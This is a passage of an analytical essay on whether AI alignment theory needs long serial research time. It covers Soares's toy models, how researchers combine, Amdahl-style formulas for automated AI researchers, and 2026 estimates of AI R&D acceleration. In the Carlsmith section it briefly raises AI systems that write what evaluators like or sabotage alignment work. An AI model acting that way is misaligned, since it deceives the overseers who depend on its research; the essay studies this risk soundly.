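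A commenter on a later post by Soares had a similar impression of other new fields. In the commenter's account, the founders' ideas attract young researchers, who spend 20 or 30 years adding details before anyone seriously criticizes the ideas, and the field takes 30 to 40 years to mature. Alignment was then perhaps 10 to 15 years old, so by this guess it would need another 15 to 30. Quantum mechanics fits the pattern fairly well, since Heisenberg and Pauli had learned the old theory of the atom as students and were in their twenties when they helped replace it. But older physicists also did some of the most important work. Born was 42 in the summer of 1925, and Schrödinger was 38 when he published the wave theory.

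Vendrov, in *All of Ivan Vendrov's Comments + Replies*, objected that the examples all come from mathematics or theory, which he considered almost uniquely serial among human activities. He argued that engineering is usually much more parallelizable, citing how quickly technology advances in wartime. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, answered that the examples were no coincidence, because nobody yet knew how to align AGI even in principle, and alignment was therefore nowhere near being a well-specified engineering problem. Once researchers had a framework, Bensinger expected that a great many engineers could work in parallel on implementing and improving it.

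If Bensinger is right, Soares's toy model underestimates the time needed, because it assumes people can work on the 180 short pieces while others are still working on the long ones. If the short pieces are engineering that cannot start until the framework is finished, the work takes at least 25 + 5 = 30 years, and a field with 26 years will fail even if nobody brings AGI forward. Wartime projects are poor evidence against this, because governments generally start crash programmes when scientists can already say what to build.

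Vendrov also raised a problem about choosing what to work on. The advice to put serial work first is most useful if someone knows which work is serial and can assign people to it. In practice, institutions often assign people badly, and researchers may learn which long piece matters only from the results of parallelizable research. Bensinger asked why Soares's argument should assume a perfect allocation of researchers, and it doesn't have to. But the less anyone can tell in advance, the less a researcher gains by picking the work that looks serial. If there are eight candidates for the four long pieces, a field can cover them all with only four extra people. If there are thousands, it may do better to spend the first few years on experiments that narrow them down, but those years then add to the serial time.

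Even the work that Soares calls parallelizable may include steps that have to happen in order. A commenter gave the example of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Thousands of people could perhaps examine different parts of a network once they had a good method, but finding the right method for a new kind of network may take several steps in sequence. Some of that work also has to wait for better AI. According to the commenter, people can't make much sense of what the components of small networks trained on handwritten digits respond to, but they mostly can for deeper networks trained on photographs.

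### Research that also speeds up AI

This last point bears directly on the excuse that Soares was attacking. His imagined AI developer is unusually conscientious and wants to build more capable systems now, so that alignment researchers have something to study, but promises to stop before the systems become dangerous. Soares answers that once humanity gets that close, it will probably have little time left, a handful of years at best. This is because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, researchers publish most of their important ideas, computer security is bad, and some people will be too excited to stop. The developer replies that those years will at least be full of researchers, because the danger will be obvious and the money good, but in the toy model extra researchers only help with the short pieces.

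Soares's argument is much stronger for theory that people can develop with pen and paper than for theory that has to wait for experiments on AI systems that don't exist yet. Suppose a ten-year chain of serial work can't start until a certain kind of AI becomes available in year 5, and AGI arrives in year 14. The theory is a year late. If that kind of AI arrives in year 2 instead, and AGI in year 13, the theory is ready in year 12, and speeding up AI has helped. If both arrive three years sooner than in the first case, the theory is still a year late.

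One reader thought the interval to protect is between when people roughly understand how AGI will work and when it becomes far more capable than humans, and guessed that each doubling of this interval might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Another replied that the interval would probably be negative, because people are likely to build such a system before they understand what it consists of, for example if an automated search through many designs produced it. In that case, theorists who waited to study the real system would have no time to do so before it far surpassed humans.

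Soares concluded that a large percentage of the people who advanced AI at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and similar companies, and justified it as helping alignment, were doing more harm than good. He made an exception for some research in agent foundations, even though it might also speed up AI. He considered it more serial than most alignment work, and thought it would solve a good part of the alignment problem if it succeeded beyond his expectations. He also thought the people doing it were less likely to publish results that beat existing systems, and that the rest of the AI field was less likely to notice if they did. But he admitted that if unusual research speeds up AI at all, it may do so by a lot, because nobody else was about to have the same idea. His own institute had pursued this kind of work, so readers had reason to examine the exception closely.

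The argument also depends on AGI having less serial depth than alignment. Another reader pointed out that AGI developers may also have steps they must complete in sequence. If so, Soares's reasoning implies that helping only with the parallelizable part of building AGI doesn't make it arrive sooner. But if developers mostly need to scale up existing methods, almost any additional effort or money brings AGI closer.

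Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, had already argued for this difference in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). "FAI" stands for friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI. Economic growth speeds up both safety research and AI development, but he thought that unfriendly AI "parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". Faster growth would therefore shorten the time available for safety research by more than it helped the researchers. Another post, *economic growth and parallelization of work*, gives two reasons for this view: safety work relies more on insights that build on one another, and unfriendly AI gains more from raw computing power.

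Paul Christiano, who also became a leading alignment researcher, doubted the argument in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He thought it required several uncertain claims to all be true, including that serial depth is the main reason safety is harder than building AI. Yudkowsky put the odds at between 2:1 and 4:1 (67 to 80%) that safety contains problems that need insight and parallelize poorly compared with the many ways of cobbling together an unsafe AI. He conceded that this was the argument's main weak point, but thought the case for safety parallelizing better was even weaker. Neither had measurements to go on, since the safety theory was unfinished and the AI had not been built.

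### Whether researchers stack

In a second post, in 2023, Soares gave a reason for his pessimism based on watching the field. He wrote that alignment researchers do not seem to stack, meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers does not let it finish in about a quarter of the time. He said that new researchers with real vision usually start their own programmes instead of joining existing ones. His examples were Yudkowsky, Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy. Adding Wentworth did not noticeably speed up Yudkowsky or Christiano, adding Shimi did not speed up any of the three, and Kosoy's work did not overlap with that of the other four.

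Soares guessed that a field could perhaps move twice as fast as one leader, because a leader may find one or two people who see the problem in nearly the same way, and support staff can help too. But he had tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to work in the same direction, and had failed. He thinks this is because there are an enormous number of possible approaches and few people have an intuition that could lead to a solution. Most people can't make progress without such an intuition, and two people who have one are unlikely to have the same one. He thinks this is healthy and that many fields began this way, but it is worrying for a field with a deadline.

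He illustrates the worry with another toy model, in which every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years. The field then finishes 30 years after the first leader began, whether it has one leader or fifty.

The evidence for this is one person's impression of five programmes over a fairly short time. It is also somewhat circular. Soares separates people with the vision to open up a promising direction from people who do incremental work. A talented researcher who joined Christiano and sped him up would probably count as a helper, while one who left to start a programme would count as a leader. Leaders will then seem not to speed up one another's programmes, almost by definition. Better evidence would be how often researchers who could have started a programme joined an existing one instead, and how its speed changed.

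Several commenters attributed the pattern to habits the field could change. In universities, reviewers expect researchers to build on earlier work, while the online forums where much alignment theory appears tend to reward new ideas in the author's own terms. One commenter thought the field would have understood agents and predictive systems several years sooner if it had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Another compared separate programmes to teams digging a tunnel from opposite ends, who can't see each other until they meet, though a third replied that nobody in alignment can tell whether the teams are digging towards each other. The standard itself also drew an objection. Hardly any large project finishes in a quarter of the time with four times the staff, as Brooks would have expected. If quadrupling the number of researchers only halved the time, they would not stack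 in Soares's sense, but a field with 30 years of work and 20 years to do it could still finish in time.

### How much additional paths help

In the 30-year model, adding paths doesn't shorten the time because Soares gives every path the same length. He acknowledges that real paths differ and that having more of them should shorten the time at least a little. The amount of time saved depends on how the paths differ.

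Suppose that each path takes ten years plus a random time that averages 20 years, so that a single path still takes 30 years on average. Let the random part follow an exponential distribution, which means that after the first ten years, an unfinished path has the same chance of succeeding in any given year. The probability that one path's random part lasts longer than t years is e^(−t/20). If n paths are independent, the probability that all of them last longer than that is e^(−nt/20), which is an exponential distribution with an average of 20/n. The expected time to the first success is therefore

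10 + 20/n years.

One commenter proposed leaving out the fixed part altogether. The expected time is then 30/n years, exactly as if all the researchers had stacked on a single project. The three assumptions give very different results:

| Independent paths | Every path takes 30 years | 10 years plus a random part averaging 20 | Entirely random, averaging 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
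| 4 | 30 years | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| 20 | 30 years | 11 years | 1.5 years |

In the middle column, the first three additional paths save 15 years, the next 16 save four, and all further paths together save less than one. The last column can't be right for large numbers, since a thousand paths would produce a theory in eleven days. Any serious approach needs some minimum time for people to learn the subject and work through the steps. So a field gains a lot from its first few separate programmes, even if none of them helps another, but later ones add little because of that minimum. Unlike adding programmes, doubling each leader's speed, which Soares thought might be possible, would halve the minimum as well.

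Assuming that the paths are independent is generous, because they may all have to wait for the same missing concept, in which case they share some of the random time. If, on average, ten of the 20 random years are shared and the other ten are separate, the expected time with n paths is 20 + 10/n years, or 22.5 years with four paths and 20.5 with twenty.

Soares's model assumes that every path succeeds, so it leaves out another benefit of having more paths. Some commenters thought it more likely that most research directions lead nowhere, and that nobody can tell which ones until someone has tried them. If each path has a 10% chance of working, a field with four paths has a 34% chance of ever finding a solution, and one with twenty has an 88% chance. This is true even if every successful path takes exactly 30 years. Failed paths may also make later ones shorter, because a newcomer who has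 read about earlier attempts can rule out many obvious ideas in weeks instead of years. Soares makes a related point, that the right approach may be visible only to people who grew up with the failures of earlier ones. That gives a field a reason to try many approaches early.

### Kidd's case for more research leads

*Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023), a memo on building up the field, starts from much the same worry as Soares and recommends more parallel work. It argues that existing teams might not have enough serial time if AGI comes soon, so the field should start more teams, with plans that are likely to fail for different reasons. It also recommends that organizations stay small, because a large one can outgrow its managers' ability to direct research.

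The middle column of the table shows when this is good advice. With a 12-year deadline, the chance that at least one path succeeds is about 10% with one path, 33% with four and 86% with twenty. With a nine-year deadline, it is zero in all three cases. Someone can agree with Kidd if they think some workable approaches are short enough, even if they don't think adding researchers makes any single approach faster.

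Kidd thinks the main shortage is of research leads, people who can choose a direction and keep it useful as AI changes. He gives several signs of this. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had shrunk partly because it could not find or train enough research managers. When one new lead joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it hired five people at once despite a long hiring freeze. Few people had founded alignment organizations, although a great many were interested in the field. Engineers and other contributors were fairly easy to train, since short courses could use ordinary machine-learning tutors. Kidd calls contributors a serial bottleneck and leads a parallel one, presumably because a lack of contributors slows each programme, while a lack of leads limits the number of programmes.

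Training leads also takes time. Kidd recommends good mentors and a group of fellow students, partly because experienced researchers know a lot that they have never written down. If a field starts with four leads and sixteen more begin three years later, the expected time to the first success is about 12.8 years, compared with 11 if all twenty had started together and 15 if no one had joined the four. If teaching also takes a year from each of the original four, the figure rises only to about 13.3. The kind of loss that made Brooks's software project late is quite small here because the newcomers don't have to coordinate with anyone after their training. These results assume that the new leads are as good and as independent as the old ones. Kidd wants students to learn how their mentors think without deferring to them, and notes that some students in a training programme had usefully criticized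 their mentors' agendas. If most students adopted those agendas instead, the field would have more people working on the same four agendas.

### Helping theorists work faster

In an online discussion that accepted Soares's view for the sake of argument, someone asked how a field could parallelize the kind of theory for which a researcher might otherwise retreat for several years. Most of the suggestions were ways to take other tasks off the theorist's hands. Assistants could find and compare papers, experts could answer questions that would otherwise take days to look up, and someone could cook and mow the lawn. This help would free up time for theory, but it wouldn't make a single chain of thought any faster. If a theorist already spends half of each working week on theory, it can at most double the pace, which matches Soares's guess for a well-supported leader.

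Tutors and distillers, who rewrite difficult research so that others can learn it faster, may do more to shorten the chain itself, since learning a colleague's result is one of its steps. If learning takes five of the 25 years in one of Soares's long pieces, and good teaching halves that time, the piece takes 22.5 years. The same saving on all four pieces would be enough to make up for bringing AGI forward by two years. Kidd suggests grouping a theorist with an experimenter and a distiller, roughly as a company has different chief officers.

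Another proposal was to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, with perhaps 1% expected to succeed. The person who asked the question liked the idea but pointed out that it does not parallelize the theory, because each team's attempt would still take as long as before.

The same proposer, who had worked in academia, guessed that two competent researchers with the same interests have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking at a new problem in a similar way and getting along well enough to make each other more productive. If those odds apply to any random pair, ten researchers form 45 pairs and have about a 4% to 20% chance of including at least one good match. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should include about 5 to 25 good matches. By this estimate, Soares's experience with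 a handful of leaders is weak evidence of how a much larger field would work. The growing number of pairs, a burden in Brooks's projects, becomes an advantage when people only need to find one good partner, though somebody would still have to introduce them.

### Whether alignment needs a complete theory

Everything so far assumes that there is a theory to finish before AGI arrives. One commenter found Soares's argument convincing only if success means a comprehensive theory of alignment. People might instead develop a craft, a set of methods that nobody can fully justify but that work well enough for systems up to a certain level of capability. They could then use those systems to help improve the methods before anyone builds more capable ones. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". The field would face a series of nearer deadlines, each requiring less work, instead of a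 single deadline 26 years away.

Engineers have often worked like this. Builders put up cathedrals long before anyone could calculate the forces in a vault, though some of the cathedrals fell down. A defender of Soares's position replied to a similar objection that the position doesn't demand perfection or a proof that a system is safe. On this view, theoretical work aims to understand how alignment works at all, and success only requires that AI does not kill everyone. A craft that met that standard would be welcome, but methods that work on weaker systems may stop working on stronger ones, perhaps without anyone noticing in time.

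A craft is therefore more likely to work if AI improves gradually. The commenter who proposed it expected at least a few years between AI as capable as a very dull person and AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, and a longer period before AI far surpassed every human. That would give researchers time to notice when a method was starting to fail and fix it. If the same change took a few weeks, they would have to rely on whatever theory they had already finished.

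## Whether fast AI researchers supply serial time

Soares's toy model assumes that researchers think at human speed. By 2025, many people who expected AI to take over research thought this assumption would soon fail. An automated researcher, an AI system that does research with little or no human direction, might complete steps that depend on one another 50 times as fast as a person. At that speed, it would finish one of Soares's 25-year pieces in six months. People who make this argument can agree with Soares that the theory requires a long chain of steps and that extra staff don't shorten it, but still expect the chain to take far less than 25 calendar years.

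### The slow corporations argument

Nobody has seen a company whose researchers work 50 times faster than people, so it is hard to judge what one would achieve. It's easier to imagine an ordinary company losing most of its time. In 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, used this to compare three imaginary AI companies. All three have the same total amount of computing to spend, but they differ in time and staff:

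| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median for a leading AI company | The usual mix | All among the world's best |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over the research, with 200,000 AI copies that each do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

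Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match SlowCorp's week of algorithmic progress. NormalCorp would therefore make at least ten times as much progress as SlowCorp. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as much time as NormalCorp, and the increase in staff is even larger than the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so its gain over NormalCorp should be at least about as large. Their best guess is a factor of 20.

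Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would achieve very little but AutomatedCorp would hardly outdo NormalCorp has to explain why more research labour stops helping at almost exactly the amount that humans happen to supply. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have similar computers. A human company would look to them much as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they could be just as sure that its researchers would run out of useful things to do.

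The two steps may differ in several ways, as Greenblatt and Lifland admit. Large companies get less out of each additional employee, which is why staff grows only fivefold in the first step but fiftyfold in the second. If output rises with staff to the power of 0.7 in the first step and 0.3 in the second, staff contributes a factor of about three both times. People also need a while to settle into a task, so it might be fairer to give SlowCorp two weeks instead of one. And raising everyone to the level of the company's best researchers, as the second step does, may matter less than losing those researchers in the first.

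Limited computing is a more serious worry. If AI companies have already balanced their spending on researchers and chips, losing labour could hurt them far more than gaining it would help. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat, but a hundred times the usual water doesn't help much on the same land. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years to 2025, so researchers can make progress with very different ratios of labour to computing. Companies also can't simply pay for faster people, so human speed is unlikely to be ideal.

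One commenter thought progress might depend instead on the number of experiments close in size to the largest current systems. That number has not grown ten-million-fold, because the systems have grown too. Researchers could hardly have developed AI that reasons at length or uses tools by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The reply was that fast researchers could settle for a smaller final system and run many experiments near that size. By one rough estimate, the smaller system would use 1,000 times less training computation, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of progress in algorithms at the old pace. Researchers who had sped up that progress 20 times would make up the loss in about three months.

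Another commenter objected that SlowCorp would fail because AI companies have built their methods around the present ratio of people to chips. With only one week, its 800 people could not finish a normal training run. A company that had always worked under such limits would have automated its experiments years earlier, and the commenter had no idea how well it would do. This objection makes it hard to rely much on the factor of ten, but it is a weaker challenge to the basic point that a large loss of serial time would seriously hurt research progress.

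The dispute about computing mostly doesn't apply to theory that needs only pen and paper, so 50 times the serial speed could bring nearly 50 times the pace of progress. But the thought experiment assumes AIs that match the best human researchers, and that assumption is most doubtful for foundational insight. A third commenter asked how a society of AIs would discover the questions that its own assumptions hide from it. The reply was that AIs as good as the best humans would be no worse at this than humans are, though the first AIs able to automate all of AI research might be less flexible thinkers than people and make up for it with speed and knowledge.

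### The human-paced share

Suppose that a theory has a depth of D years at human speed. AI takes over most of the chain and works at serial speed s, but a fraction h of the chain still runs at human or physical speed. That fraction is the human-paced share. The slow part takes hD years and the fast part takes (1 − h)D/s years. They can't overlap, so the whole takes

D(h + (1 − h)/s) years.

This is Amdahl's formula with the speed of a single worker in place of the number of workers. For one of Soares's 25-year pieces it gives these calendar times:

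| Human-paced share | s = 10 | s = 50 | s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 years | 6 months | 9 days |
| 0.02 | 3 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 4.8 years | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.3 | 9.3 years | 7.9 years | 7.5 years |

At a serial speed of 50, leaving 2% of the chain to people doubles the total time. If people do 10%, the piece takes nearly three years, and making the AI another 20 times faster saves only about five months. Halving the human share to 5% would save more than a year.

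The formula can also be used to compare Greenblatt and Lifland's guesses with other estimates. If all of AutomatedCorp's gain came from speed, a twentyfold gain at s = 50 would imply a human-paced share of about 3%, and a tenfold gain about 8%. At those shares, a theory with a depth of 25 years would take between 15 months and two and a half years.

### What would still run at human speed

In pure theory, people might still have to judge whether a definition captures what they care about, read the results, and agree on which direction to take. Suppose a 25-year chain, at 250 working days a year, has 100 points where the AI stops while someone spends two days deciding whether to go on. These reviews take up only 3.2% of the chain, but at s = 50 they lengthen the work from six months to about 15. Office hours add to the delay, because an AI that does 50 human working days of research every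 24 hours loses about 33 of them if it waits 16 hours overnight for an answer.

A fast AI researcher doesn't have to wait for human review. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Carlsmith describes AIs that keep working while people evaluate the work as it appears, so review uses calendar time only when people find a problem and step in. Even a bad mistake would cause only a short delay by historical standards. Einstein's error about flat space delayed him by almost three years, which is about three weeks at a serial speed of 50. But the AI would have to notice the error itself, or wait for someone who could. People also need time to understand a theory before they can responsibly rely on it, even if this doesn't slow its discovery.

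Empirical work is harder to speed up, and much of the delay has nothing to do with humans. If a theory needs eight three-month training runs in sequence, those runs take two years no matter how fast the researchers think. Fast researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and run smaller ones, but they can't avoid waiting altogether. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, and that computing will matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

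The human-paced share is a fraction of the longest chain of dependent steps, but companies mostly report shares of working time. Tasks that the AI isn't waiting for add nothing to the human-paced share, even if they take up half of someone's week. A manager who spends ten minutes approving each experiment may add a great deal to it.

### The dispute over AI 2027

Many of these issues came up in a debate about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and other forecasters published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI first surpasses every human research engineer and makes AI progress five times as fast. AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher raises the factor to 25, and two later stages raise it to 250 and 2,000. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* praised the scenario as the best-researched argument for short timelines, but questioned whether AI could speed up every part of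 the work enough to make progress that fast.

The critic gave an example of the problem in the comments. Suppose AI research and development consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and no better at the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so AI can speed up the whole by a factor of 100 at most.

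One reader reversed this argument with an example. Suppose 199 activities would each take people a year and one would take them a century. An AI that was only half as good as people at some of the short activities, but a hundred times better at the long one, could finish in two years. The critic replied that AI development has no such single bottleneck and asked the reader to name one. The critic is probably right about AI development. But a theory that lacks only one definition might resemble the reader's example, and the time AI saved would then depend almost entirely on whether it is good at finding definitions.

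Another reply did more damage to the original criticism. *AI 2027* defines its superhuman researcher as at least as good as the best human at the whole job and about 30 times faster. Even at the ten activities where it is only as good as a person, it finishes 30 times sooner, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. The critic pointed out that speed is of little use where the AI is incompetent, because if it can't choose good experiments, a huge number of fast copies will choose bad ones. The defender agreed, but said that such an AI would not yet be the superhuman researcher in the scenario.

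The critic and the defender ended up largely agreeing about where they disagreed. The critic doubted that people without AI help could get from the superhuman engineer to the superhuman researcher in 1.5 to 10 years, as the scenario supposes, and thought AI would speed up research less during that period than the scenario assumes. In a follow-up post, the critic acknowledged misunderstanding what the scenario meant by a superhuman researcher, but still found the highest speedup factors hard to believe. The defender also thought those factors were too high, but mainly because of limited computing power.

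So Amdahl's law doesn't rule out a fast AI supplying serial time once it can do every step. But alignment theorists may need help before then, from AI that is very fast at most steps and poor at a few. In the formula, those few steps count toward the human-paced share until AI can do them well.

### Whether fast thinking adds up to long thinking

An AI's serial speed depends on more than how fast it writes. A person speaking steadily produces perhaps three or four tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so a model that wrote 100 tokens a second would put its thoughts into words about 30 times as fast. If it needed ten times as many tokens to reach the same conclusion, it would be only three times as fast as a person thinking aloud. Greenblatt and Lifland's serial speed of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock, which leaves about 17 for everything else, including better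 coordination and handing easy tasks to weaker models. They think the first automated researchers may well be slower than this, because reasoning well may take a lot of computing, but they expect the speed to rise quickly as costs fall.

A model can use only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. At 100 tokens a second, it would fill a million-token context in under three hours, and more than 3,000 of them in a year. For its fiftieth research year to build on the first, it has to pass on what it learned through notes, or its developers have to train it further on its own work. Notes can omit details that turn out to matter later. Wiles completed his proof with an approach he had abandoned three years earlier. A summary might well have recorded that approach as a dead end and left out the details that made it worth reviving.

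People forget too, and long theories have always depended on papers and notebooks. An AI that can search everything it has written may be better off than Wiles was. But Wiles also spent years changing how he thought about the problem, and it isn't clear how much of that kind of learning can be recorded in notes.

Errors can also build up. If every day of work carries a 1% chance of a mistake that nobody catches, a 100-day project comes out right 37% of the time and a 1,000-day project almost never does. Human researchers avoid this by noticing that something is wrong and going back. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*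 (2026). Long projects can survive such mistakes if someone finds them that quickly.

OpenAI estimated that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If each longer task were two shorter ones in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, the agents would have succeeded at only 21% of the longer ones. They did better, which suggests that they recover from some mistakes, or that failure depends more on the kind of task than on its length. Success does vary with the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and that mix changed during the year.

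In September, OpenAI described its system as an automated research intern that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. A 25-year piece of work, by comparison, contains more than 6,000 working days. An AI that can plan and correct itself over a few days might be able to do the same over months on a project with a fixed goal, but it's less obvious that this would work for theory in which the researcher has to keep changing the question.

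Longer tasks take a lot of work to test, because someone has to work out how long they would take a person and whether the AI succeeded. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure even as they improve.

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical piece from 2025, argued that language models had improved only at shallow thinking and lacked what lets an experienced mechanic diagnose an engine from its clicking without being able to explain how. This already looks too pessimistic. OpenAI researchers interviewed by the company in 2026 said that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor. They still complained about the agents' research judgement, though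 one had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

### When capability research speeds up too

If AI makes alignment theory faster, it will probably also bring forward the AI systems that the theory is for. Let W be the number of years until those systems arrive if research continues at its old pace, and suppose AI speeds up capability research by a factor of c and theory by a factor of t. The systems then arrive in W/c years and the theory takes D/t years, so the theory is ready in time if

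t/c ≥ D/W.

In Soares's example, the theory needs 25 years of work (D) and AGI is 26 years away (W), so theory has to speed up at least 0.96 times as much as capability research to be finished in time. If both become 20 times faster, the theory takes 15 months and AGI arrives about 18 days later. Without the speed-up, researchers would have had a year to check the theory and put it to use. If AGI were only five years away at the old pace, theory would have to speed up five times as much as capability research.

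A head start also matters. Suppose capability research becomes ten times faster six months before theory does. When theory speeds up, capability research has already completed five of its 26 years of work, while theory has completed half a year of its 25. From then on, theory's speedup must be about 17% larger than capability research's for theory to finish in time.

The reply that AI supplies serial time is therefore incomplete. AI might fit 25 years of dependent steps into one calendar year, but it doesn't follow that people will have that year.

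### The acceleration measured in 2026

The best measurement of c comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based on an eleven-week study inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

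Other ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt, whose thought experiment predicted a huge gain from full automation, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

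To double overall progress, researchers probably have to get much more than twice as much done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, and AI has sped up only the algorithms, so those must be improving two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. Faster research also uses up useful ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve.

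Cotra compares this to every researcher living in a "time warp bubble" and experiencing ten days for each day outside. She doesn't compare it to each researcher leading a team of ten, because ten people don't get ten times as much done. If the time warp comparison is right, AI is already supplying something like serial time, at least to people who develop AI.

Some other figures make a factor of ten look high. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, where leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Even if that 26% took no time, AI would have to make the remaining 74% more than seven times faster to reach a factor of ten overall. It could do so, since people also use AI for work they lead, but that would be a remarkable amount of help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*,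 argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy them more computing for experiments. Counting this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which progress in algorithms grows with labour to the power 0.55 and experimental computing to the power 0.45. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must have become 5.3 times as effective, but only three times as effective if experimental computing has also doubled relative to its old trend.

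An earlier estimate was based on Anthropic's statement that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded, in an analysis published in July (METR, 2026), that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagreed. One commenter thought people might just be testing more ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before, which would mean hardly any gain for a theorist.

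### Whether theory or capability research gains more

In Cotra's calculation, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles overall progress in AI development, because development also needs computing and experiments. Pen-and-paper theory needs very little of either, so it could gain more from faster labour. If AI made alignment theorists ten times as fast, t/c would be five, and in Soares's example the theory would be ready in two and a half years, while AGI would take 13. But if AI sped up theory by only 20%, the theory would take almost 21 years and arrive nearly eight years too late. Theory would have to go about 1.9 times as fast to be ready when AGI arrives.

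Fast AI researchers may well help theory much less than they help AI development. Capability researchers can see from a test score within days or weeks whether an idea helped. Developers can also train AI on such scores, so AI improves fastest at this kind of work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to keep improving it there. Nobody has a test score for whether a definition of agency is right. METR's acceleration concerns well-specified tasks, and the weak research judgement that OpenAI's staff complained about probably matters more to a theorist than to someone fixing a training run. OpenAI warned in September that it could not assume that progress in alignment and safety would keep pace.

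Carlsmith is more optimistic, although he treats the difficulty of evaluating research as a central obstacle to automating it. The same difficulty slows the automation of capability research and much other valuable work, so many people will be trying to overcome it. Much alignment research also looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, and they can check some of the rest with formal methods. Carlsmith would automate those parts first and use the resulting AI workers to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research, for instance by studying how AI systems behave when nobody can check their answers directly.

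He also gives reasons for doubt. In conceptual research, people often have no better test than thinking about a result and deciding whether it seems right, and alignment researchers already disagree about whose work is good. They can usually assume that a human colleague is at least trying to get it right, but an AI may have learned to write what its evaluators like, or may even be sabotaging the work. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few good examples to train AI on. And if AI becomes good at science in general only after it has transformed capability research, much of the time for alignment research may be gone.

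His plan also adds sequential steps. If conceptual research can't be automated until evaluation methods improve, and improving them first requires empirical work on AI systems, theory will speed up later than capability research. This head start for capability research was very damaging in the earlier example, but it may be worth accepting if fast theorists whom nobody can evaluate would mostly produce convincing mistakes.

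Carlsmith therefore considers restraint in developing capabilities extremely important even if the automation of alignment research succeeds. In the formula, halving c helps as much as doubling t. Such restraint may be difficult, however. In August 2026, OpenAI's security rules restricted work on its most capable class of models, and within a week that class's computing use fell by 59% in the training OpenAI analysed. Increased computing for its other models offset about 85% of the drop.

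## How much many AI copies add

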